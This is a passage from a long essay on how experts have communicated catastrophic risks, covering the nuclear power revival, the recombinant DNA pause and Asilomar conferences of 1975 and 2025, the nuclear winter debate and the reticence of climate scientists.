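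Fear and cost were partly linked. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required expensive changes, some to reactors already half built, and lawsuits delayed projects while interest on the loans mounted. Some of this spending corrected real faults in operator training and control rooms that the accident had exposed. France, which had a state-owned utility and a standard design, built more than fifty reactors in the same period despite large protests. Fear seems to have harmed the industry most where it was already in financial trouble and where opponents could delay projects through courts and local governments.

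Secrecy made the fear worse. By withholding the update of WASH-740, the AEC gave critics a reason to assume it was hiding something, and the worst-case estimate came out anyway, without a credible probability. Officials had believed that publishing a frightening estimate would harm nuclear power more than suppressing it. They might have kept more trust if, in 1965, they had published the estimate of 45,000 deaths and admitted that nobody knew how likely such an accident was. Accidents added to the fear. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last three in April 2023 while it was still burning coal.

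### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Public opinion has since become more favourable. Gallup found in March 2025 that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, up from 44% in 2016, and Pew found 59% in favour of more plants, up from 43% in 2020. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to aim to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. A month later the World Bank ended its long-standing refusal to finance nuclear power.

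Investment in nuclear power has risen more slowly than enthusiasm for it. The International Energy Agency expected the world to spend about $75 billion on nuclear power in 2025, 50% more than five years earlier, compared with $450 billion on solar power. Much of the new American demand for nuclear power comes from technology companies that need electricity for data centres. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements for up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035. Some of that power would come from types of reactor that no company has yet run commercially, and their cost is as uncertain as that of the first reactors was in 1954.

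Three Mile Island is part of the revival. Its undamaged first reactor ran for decades after the accident and closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output for twenty years, and in November 2025 the government lent the owner $1 billion to help reopen it.

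## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from unrelated species, and some of them feared that they would create a new disease by accident. They expected epidemics rather than extinction, but nobody could say how far one might spread. A damaged reactor can release only the radioactive material it contains, but a microbe that escapes from a laboratory can multiply. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's warning that accidents in this field would be "self-replicating and could also be contagious". The biologists publicised the hazard before they had any estimate of it, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had kept its worst estimates from the public.

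### Genes from a tumour virus

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has joined from different sources. Many bacteria carry plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that can pass from one bacterium to another. To add a gene to a plasmid, the researcher cuts the ring with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. Some of these enzymes leave ends that stick to any DNA cut in the same way. The researcher lets the pieces join and puts the enlarged ring into a bacterium, which copies the new gene every time it divides. Cohen describes in *The Manipulation of Genes* how he, Herbert Boyer and two colleagues did this in 1973 with parts of two plasmids.

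The first alarm arose because the bacterium they used, *Escherichia coli*, lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus, and his student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether *E. coli* would copy the result. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course, one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Mertz did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people", as she put it in the history magazine Distillations.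 Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

There was little evidence of danger. In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and found no proof that any virus they worked with caused cancer in people. The virus SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the millions who received it showed no sign of extra cancers. One speaker suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for controlling cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

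### The pause of 1974

In June 1973 Boyer told a research meeting in New Hampshire about the plasmid work, and someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two worried participants approached the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale. The next morning those still present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Söll (1973) wrote to its president that the technique might create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and asked for a committee to study the matter. They published a version of the letter in *Science*. Paul Marks, who headed the Academy's medical division, was as concerned about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards.

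The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group in April 1974. According to Time's 1977 cover story *Doomsday*, Berg was "really shocked" that some researchers had been requesting plasmids so they could add tumour virus genes to them, much as he had once planned to do. Norton Zinder, another member of the group, said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do such experiments.

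That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new abilities to resist antibiotics or make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. The eleven signatories stated that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Like Szilard, they called for precautions, but they shared Fermi's reluctance to make strong claims.

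In a field this competitive, scientists who did not believe the warning would have had little reason to give up experiments, so the pause was good evidence that the signatories were sincere, though not that they were right. The pause also affected some researchers more than others. Fredrickson repeats an account in which Stanley Cohen discovered that Berg's group had included no plasmid specialists, feared that it would single out his field, and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg then invited him to sign.

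According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a presidential bioethics commission, no scientist is known to have broken the moratorium. In 1939, by contrast, a single laboratory in Paris had defeated Szilard's plan for secrecy. The biologists had several advantages over Szilard. They were not facing a war, they could make their case openly, and a few public bodies paid for most of the work. French officials, for example, applied the moratorium when they reviewed grants.

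### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting that decided whether to end the pause took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. Nearly all were scientists, including a few from companies such as Merck and General Electric, but a small group of lawyers also took part. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the end. They could tape the sessions for their own use but not broadcast them. The embargo let scientists change their minds without having it reported the next day, and gave reporters time to learn the subject, but it also meant that the public heard about the decision only after the scientists had made it. The stories that followed were mostly respectful.

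The most useful new idea was biological containment, which Brenner promoted energetically. Laboratories already used physical barriers such as sealed cabinets. Brenner wanted researchers also to use bacteria and plasmids too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. If one procedure in 1,000 lets bacteria escape, and one escape in a million leads to their survival, then bacteria become established after one procedure in a billion, provided the two failures are independent. The fault trees for reactors had depended on the same assumption of independence. It is easier to defend here, because an accident such as spilling a flask is unlikely to also restore a bacterium's missing genes.

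The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
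| Low | Combining DNA from microbes that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates mist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inward, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could produce a severe biological hazard | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
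| Too high for existing laboratories | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, or genes for toxins | Postponement |

The scientists at Asilomar admitted that their first estimates of the risks were intuitive, and they expected many of the hazards to prove smaller or less likely than they suspected. They therefore wanted strict rules at the start and regular revision later.

Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, thought that most of the people making these estimates were unqualified. He asked the plasmid panel which of its members had experience with germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions the panel proposed. Singer asked what had changed in six months.

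On the third evening the lawyers described what might happen if someone fell ill and sued, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. One of them, Alexander Capron, recalled telling the scientists that if they did not act, "there would be others who would step in" (Michigan Public, 2025). Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to agree. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and at noon the next day it passed with four or five votes against. Two of the opponents, Watson and Cohen, had signed the original call for a pause. Within a day the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories.

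### Weapons, ethics and a patent

The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons, which a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with. But the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it. The omission mattered because using weakened bacteria protects people only from accidents, and a government that wants to spread a disease will choose a hardy strain.

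They also left out the question of whether people should alter human genes. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch (2025) quotes, said the discussion was "on the means, not the ends". On the third morning participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the public must take part. The conference did not discuss it. Leaving out these subjects probably made agreement possible in four days, but it limited what the agreement could settle.

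The agenda did not cover money either. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on the basic technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

### The Cambridge hearings

In 1976 Harvard was preparing a laboratory for moderate-risk experiments, which the NIH's new guidelines called P3. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings that summer and told reporters that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". MIT's film of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), shows him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", since most people in the room did not know their abbreviations. The city council obtained a moratorium on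 P3 work, which eventually lasted about seven months, and asked for a board of citizens to examine the question.

The city manager rejected filling the board with supporters and opponents of the research. According to Cambridge Day, the members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research. They heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 they decided unanimously that the work could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The most important was that all P3 experiments should use specially weakened *E. coli*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this stricter than necessary. But in Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, he and George Wald, the research's best-known opponent at Harvard, both praised the board's work. The council put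 almost all the recommendations into law, and even Vellucci voted for them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

Scientists had feared that laypeople would panic or fail to understand the subject, but after four months of study the board reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts. The board got much of its technical information from those experts, so its agreement was not wholly independent evidence that the work was safe. It did show that when citizens have time to ask questions, frightening publicity need not determine what they decide.

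### The campaign against a federal law

Elsewhere, fears spread well beyond gut bacteria. When scientists met at the National Academy in March 1977, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" and held up a banner quoting Hitler on the perfect race. Congress already had two bills before it, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Supporters of a law had a strong practical argument because the NIH guidelines bound only researchers with government grants, not private companies.

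Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Scientists objected that it would create needless bureaucracy and give non-biologists too much control. The journalist Walter Sullivan noted in *Legislative the Laboratories* that the legislation was advancing just as some of those who had first raised the alarm became convinced that the work was safe.

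Harvard wanted a federal law on recombinant DNA research, as long as it would override stricter local rules like those in Cambridge. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 campuses. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* (1978) that a congressman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Kennedy wanted to let towns set stricter standards, and the dispute over this helped stall the legislation. None of the sixteen bills passed. Many companies then followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily.

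The guidelines had some perverse effects. In early 1977 a team in San Francisco copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The team had confused the two terms. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was technically worse and turned out to be less safe. They announced their success at a press conference without mentioning the breach, which a reporter revealed four months later.

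### The evidence for looser rules

Most researchers used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a patient in the 1920s and had been kept in laboratories since. The crucial question was whether a foreign gene could make it capable of causing an epidemic. Anderson and another British researcher had already told the Asilomar conference about experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other bacteria in the gut. Specialists in infectious disease examined the question in detail at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the danger was not serious. A bacterium needs several abilities to settle in the gut, resist the body's defences and spread, and a stray piece of DNA would not supply them all. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the papers from a K-12 risk assessment workshop.

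Other findings supported the same conclusion. The altered bacteria that researchers had tested competed poorly with their unaltered relatives. There were growing signs that similar exchanges of DNA happened in nature. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to produce a working toxin or hormone in a bacterium.

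The NIH held a public meeting on looser guidelines in December 1977 and adopted a major revision a year later. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had signed the open letter to the Asilomar conference, complained that the agency was acting "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". This was unfair to the Falmouth specialists, but King was right that the NIH had done little systematic testing of its own. It was also awkward that the agency both funded the research and wrote the rules. The Falmouth specialists' conclusion covered only accidents with K-12, not hardier microbes or people who set out to make a dangerous microbe.

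By the autumn of 1977, one signatory of the 1974 letter had written that three years of experience had changed his assessment of the risks. Many scientists told public hearings that they had exaggerated the danger at first. Changing one's mind about a risk is different from regretting the precaution, but people often blurred the two. One person quoted in Distillations called the decision right "in that time and place" but did not know whether they would make it again.

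### Precaution, false alarm or self-interest

The pause is easiest to defend as responsible precaution at its start in 1974. It delayed two kinds of experiment for seven months, when the possible harm was large and nobody had studied it. Berg and his colleagues did not claim more than they knew, and they wrote rules that they expected to loosen. The burden on laboratories grew after Asilomar, as they paid for special facilities and waited for permission, and it is harder to justify after the evidence of 1977.

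Anderson's complaint supports the view that the alarm was needless. Berg's committee could have consulted more specialists in infection before going to the press, and they could have told the molecular biologists early on that a laboratory strain does not easily cause an epidemic. But some of the evidence was not yet available, since important experiments had only just been finished when the conference met. Even Anderson voted for the final statement, because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The alarm about K-12 was excessive, but nobody had shown this in 1974.

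Critics have also seen Asilomar as a successful effort by scientists to keep control of regulation. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, calls it "an inherently political event", designed to support voluntary controls under the NIH. Cobb agrees that the participants accepted rules because they feared harsher ones from the government. The lawyers' evening, the closed guest list and the later lobbying all fit this account. However, it does not explain why scientists raised concerns in 1971 and 1973, when no legislator was threatening to regulate gene splicing and the easiest way to avoid attention would have been to say nothing. Concern about safety seems to have led to the pause, while the wish to stay in control strongly influenced how it ended. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the conference's real legacy is this model of scientists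 governing themselves, rather than its rules.

The early safety record of recombinant DNA research was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. People often settle the argument by pointing out that no recombinant organism has caused the feared epidemic, and in 1977 opponents of the federal bills cited more than 250 investigations without any sign of harm. But if each had carried a one per cent chance of disaster, there would still have been about an eight per cent chance of completing 250 of them safely. A cancer that takes decades to appear would not have shown up by then. Researchers had also worked behind barriers and avoided the experiments that looked most dangerous, so their record could not show what would have happened without the rules.

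The record since then is much stronger, because laboratories have done far more of this work under much looser rules. It is good evidence that ordinary gene splicing with weakened bacteria is safe, but it cannot show that every possible recombinant organism is harmless or that the pause was foolish. Fredrickson argues that anyone judging the 1975 decision should ignore both the absence of disasters and the benefits that followed, since the participants could not have known about either.

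### The 2025 meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the organisers invited social scientists, activists, artists and many young researchers, and put weapons on the programme. Participants also discussed artificial intelligence and mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. One scientist offered to drink his own engineered bacteria, much as another had reported doing in 1975 to show that his were safe.

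The wider guest list made agreement harder. Participants published 27 "entreaties" instead of voting on one statement, and each entreaty needed support from only a tenth of those attending. During the meeting, civil society groups issued a statement warning that scientists must not regulate themselves, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). Cobb noticed little discussion of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had raised the subject.

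The entreaty on artificial intelligence borrowed directly from 1975 in proposing "data access levels," which would limit who could use biological AI models according to the risk, as containment levels do for microbes. It also proposed confidential records of orders for synthetic DNA. Participants had a recent example of how limits on data can fail, described in Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that generates genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the data back in and posted the altered model online. Anyone can copy a model and undo its restrictions, so it is harder to contain than a weakened bacterium, which dies if it escapes. Those who proposed the access levels accepted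 that they would not be enough without other measures, such as checks on who the users are.

Cobb concluded that people should debate a technology before large financial interests depend on it. In 1974, when no company had a product to sell, a letter from eleven scientists was enough to stop the riskiest gene-splicing experiments. Cobb thinks it is already too late to do much about AI this way, but not about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made.

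## Nuclear winter and the reticence of climate scientists

In 1983 five American scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could make a nuclear war far deadlier than the explosions alone would, even in countries that no bomb had hit. The biologists at Asilomar had made reporters wait until the end of their meeting, but the five took their warning to a mass audience before their paper was published. Critics accused them of hype, and climate scientists have faced the same charge ever since. Yet when researchers compared forecasts of global warming with what happened, they found that more forecasts were too low than too high.

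### From burning cities to failed harvests

Burning cities give off soot, the black part of smoke. Soot absorbs sunlight but lets most of the earth's heat escape into space. *Nuclear winter* (Levi and Rothman, 1985) calls this an "inverse greenhouse effect". On the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop and crops fail. How long the cold lasts depends on how high the soot rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes most smoke within weeks. The stratosphere above it has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight can also lift soot higher by warming the particles, which heat the air around them and make it rise.

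The research began in 1971, when the spacecraft Mariner 9 found Mars covered by a dust storm, and the astronomer Carl Sagan and others measured how much the dust cooled the surface. They later applied this work to volcanic eruptions on Earth. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight would be lost if a nuclear war burned a million square kilometres of forest, and suggested that cities might produce even more smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, then calculated the effect on temperature. Their paper, *Nuclear winter* (1983), appeared in *Science*.

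In their main example, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 5,000 megatons of weapons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), a fifth of the total on cities and industry. Sunlight at ground level fell to a few per cent of normal. In many simulated wars of about this size, land temperatures fell to between −15 °C and −25 °C. The team also reported that only 100 megatons, exploded over city centres, could keep land below freezing for months.

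These temperatures depended mainly on the quantity of smoke. The team calculated it by multiplying four numbers: the area burned, the fuel consumed per square metre, the share of that fuel that became smoke, and the share of the smoke that rain did not remove at once. For the outer parts of cities, they assumed that fire would burn 228,000 square kilometres and consume 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or 3.4 billion tonnes in all. If 4.5% of this became smoke and rain removed a quarter of the smoke, 115 million tonnes would remain. Smoke from city centres and forests brought the total to about 210 million tonnes.

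Nobody knew any of the four numbers well. Levi and Rothman combined plausible ranges for each and found that the total could be anywhere from 4 to 318 million tonnes. This range matters because light falls off exponentially as smoke thickens. The share of light from an overhead sun that escapes absorption is *e*^(−*τ*), where *τ* is the absorption optical depth, a measure of how much light the smoke absorbs. The team's figures gave a *τ* of 1.6, which lets through about 20% of the light, and less when the sun is lower. A tenth as much smoke would let through 85%.

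The climate model was simple too. It treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column above a planet without oceans, and it assumed that the smoke spread instantly and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. Real smoke would be patchy and let more sunlight through, and oceans would warm the land. The team estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts. But some omissions made the forecast too mild. Early models did not simulate how sunlight heats soot and makes it rise above the rain. When a later three-dimensional simulation included this heating, ten times as much smoke remained after 20 days as would have remained without it.

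The 100-megaton result was the most misleading. Levi and Rothman found that the team had changed several assumptions for this case, which produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the assumptions in the main example would have. Although the total yield was small, the bombs would have to burn an area equal to the centres of about 1,000 cities, with a total population of more than 500 million.

### *Parade* before *Science*

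Most people first heard of nuclear winter from Sagan, who was famous for the television series *Cosmos*. His article *Nuclear Winter* (1983) appeared on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. A two-day conference to announce the findings opened in Washington the next day. *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account, reports that the conference organisers had hired a public relations agency in April and that the campaign cost $100,000.

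The *Parade* article was more alarming than the paper. Sagan gave the temperature in the main example as −25 °C, the cold end of the range in the paper's abstract, and did not mention that the model had no oceans. He also wrote of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species", where the abstract had "a serious threat to human survivors". The climate model could not support this claim of existential risk, which rested on biologists' judgment of how people, crops and wild species would cope with combined cold, darkness and radiation.

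Because the researchers went public first, other scientists had no published paper to compare with the headlines for almost two months, and some never forgave this. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critical blog post, quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" in memory. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

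The critics' case is weaker than the dates suggest, because the findings had already faced scrutiny. Sagan explained in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), an article in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, that the team had presented them in detail to almost 100 scientists in April. Weapons scientists also knew of the work before *Science* published it. According to a history reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2024), a longer version of the paper had been circulating privately for some months when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, conducted its own internal study in August.

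Sagan also argued that experts had a record of underestimating nuclear weapons. A 1954 test released about twice the expected energy and dropped fallout on an inhabited atoll more than 200 kilometres away. Sagan asked whether, "with billions of lives at stake," conservatism lay in assuming that the results would be better or worse than the team had calculated.

High stakes are a reason for precaution, but they do not make a forecast more likely to be right. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan acknowledged that air currents might reduce the cooling by about 30%, but he left this correction out of the discussion "to provide a small margin of safety". An engineer may build a bridge to carry twice the expected traffic, but should still report the expected traffic accurately. Sagan did state the correction openly, and he also left out an effect that would have made the cold last longer. The decision to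 publicise the findings after the April review is easier to defend than the way the *Parade* article presented them.

Politics shaped the argument on both sides. Sagan wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. The *Reason* article called the TTAPS study brilliant but its assumptions close to a worst case, and argued that the same danger was a reason for newer weapons, missile defences and attacks that avoided cities. The historian Andrew Ross, in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), describes a long feud between Sagan and Edward Teller of Livermore, who called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that a nuclear war might cool the earth, but said there were too many uncertainties to know. Ross points out that Teller's laboratory stood to gain from President Reagan's military build-up.

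### Milder forecasts and the Kuwait oil fires

The publicity led American and international agencies to pay for several large studies. Models that included oceans and moving air generally showed less cooling. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two climate scientists in Colorado, reported much milder effects than TTAPS had and argued that the apocalyptic conclusions had become very improbable. Some people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn" instead.

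A nuclear autumn could still cause a famine, because crops fail long before the ground freezes. By Sagan's figures, a drop of 12 to 15 °C would wipe out American wheat and corn, and just 1 °C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. The newer results therefore weakened the claim about extinction much more than the claim about starvation.

Critics often missed this difference. Russell Seitz declared the theory dead in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986), a *Wall Street Journal* article that opened with Sagan's own statement in *Foreign Affairs* that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. The TTAPS scientists, however, wrote in *Climate and Smoke* (1990) that corrections to their many assumptions had largely cancelled out and that the predicted effects had changed little. According to Ross's summary, the large studies softened the most extreme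 forecasts of freezing but still found that a major war would have catastrophic effects on the climate.

In January 1991 Sagan and Turco applied their methods to a real war. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and threatened to set fire to its oil wells. On 22 January Sagan said on the television programme *Nightline* that the effects would be very similar to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America. He said this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia. Sagan and Turco were more careful in print. In *Soot clouds over Islam* (1991), which the Los Angeles Times ran nearly unchanged as *A Weapon Beyond Control*, they admitted they could not be certain, but thought the danger to the food of hundreds of millions of people was likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

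Iraqi forces did set the wells alight. Hobbs and Radke used aircraft to measure the smoke for *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 11 °C below normal. But most of the smoke rose only about three kilometres, and the Asian monsoon did not fail. Zimmer (1992) gave several reasons in the magazine *Discover*. The soot was only about half as dark as expected, so it absorbed less sunlight and rose less. It also mixed with water, which probably helped rain wash it out, and firefighters put out the last fire in November, although some early estimates had been three years.

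Other experts had been closer to the truth. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* (1991) reports that both the British Meteorological Office and Livermore expected strong local cooling but little effect on global temperatures. But some of the reassurance was wrong. One expert in the Los Angeles Times' *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded* (1991) thought Iraq was unlikely to be able to sabotage or bomb every well because they were so spread out, but about 650 wells burned.

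The failed forecast damaged Sagan's credibility more than it damaged the theory. The fires produced less than 1% of the smoke that a full nuclear war might, and smoke from scattered wells does not rise as high as smoke from a burning city because the heat is far less concentrated. The discovery that the soot mixed with water was more relevant to the theory, since TTAPS had assumed that most smoke would not be washed out by rain. Turco blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out, and you get saddled with one prediction". That explains *Nightline*, but the newspaper article had room for contingencies and still greatly overestimated the danger.

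### The dispute since 2007

Research on nuclear winter largely stopped after the Cold War. It resumed in 2007, when some of the original scientists and younger colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that it might cause harmful cooling worldwide, though not a nuclear winter. A later study predicted that such a war would cut Chinese rice production for a decade. Another calculated that a war between the United States and Russia, even with their reduced arsenals, could cool the earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age.

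Scientists at the American weapons laboratories disagreed. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos published a study of a regional war that found a much smaller effect on the climate. Both sides mostly accept that a large mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much soot would get there.

Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own and did not say which camp was right. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, because many older studies had assumed far larger arsenals than exist today. It also found that the fires were among the greatest sources of uncertainty, because researchers have poor data on how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns and how much soot the fires would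 release, much the same quantities that TTAPS had to guess in 1983.

The committee recommended that research groups run different models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members at the launch urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". This advice is sensible for estimating the most likely effects, but an assessment of existential risk must also include the extreme cases.

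Much uncertainty remains, partly because few governments have funded research to reduce it. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory that works for the American military, found that government interest had stayed low despite the serious effects predicted for regional wars. The United Nations has ordered a study due in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for it, and the United States abstained.

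### Being effective and being honest

Stephen Schneider helped moderate the claims about nuclear winter, but critics of climate science remember him for seeming to recommend exaggeration. They quote his remark that climate scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. *Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, reprints the whole passage, which gives a different impression.

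Schneider was describing what he called a "double ethical bind". As scientists, he and his colleagues had promised to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat. But as human beings, they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage, and the media had no time for caveats. In his remark about scary scenarios, he was explaining what scientists had to do to get that coverage. He then said that each scientist must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

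Without that last sentence, Schneider seems to be planning to exaggerate rather than worrying about it. The full passage still leaves a difficulty, because choosing a balance implies that a scientist might give up some honesty. Sagan's two minutes on *Nightline* show how this can happen even when a scientist believes the warning. Schneider offered no formula for avoiding it.

### Erring on the side of least drama

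Brysse and colleagues examined whether climate scientists had exaggerated. They gathered earlier comparisons of forecasts with outcomes, mostly forecasts from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research. They also interviewed scientists who had worked on the ozone layer and Antarctic ice.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
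| Sea level, IPCC report of 2001: a rise of less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature, IPCC report of 2001: a range of possible warming | 0.33 °C in the 16 years from 1990, in the upper part of the range |
| Arctic summer sea ice, models in the IPCC report of 2007: gradual decline | Less ice in the summer of 2007 than any of the models had simulated |
| Temperature and sea level, first IPCC report, 1990 | Both rose less than the central forecast |
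| Arctic ozone, NASA warning of February 1992: possible severe loss that spring | No ozone hole that year, after a warmer winter than expected |

Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tended to err "on the side of least drama". Their best example is the IPCC's 2007 forecast that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The IPCC did not trust any method for forecasting how the ice would speed up, so its figures assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about the same rate. It explained this in the report, but a reader who looked only at the numbers would have missed it. If there was, say, a one-in-five chance that faster ice would add a metre, leaving out that possibility would understate the expected rise by 20 centimetres. Individual scientists soon published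 estimates as high as two metres.

The interviews are more direct evidence that experts held back. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than those in the report. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. These are the recollections of a few people, but they describe a gap between what scientists thought privately and what they said publicly, which comparing forecasts with outcomes could not reveal.

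In 2007 the climate scientist James Hansen complained of "scientific reticence" about the ice sheets. Hansen thought that colleagues loaded their papers with caveats because they feared being even slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues objected that a general fear of error should produce mistakes in both directions. They preferred Hansen's later explanation, that scientists fear raising a false alarm more than they fear doing too little about a real danger.

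NASA's ozone warning shows why scientists might be reticent. The science behind the warning was sound, but when no Arctic ozone hole appeared, the *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating panic for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. In the spring of 2011, the Arctic did lose about as much ozone as the Antarctic does in some years.

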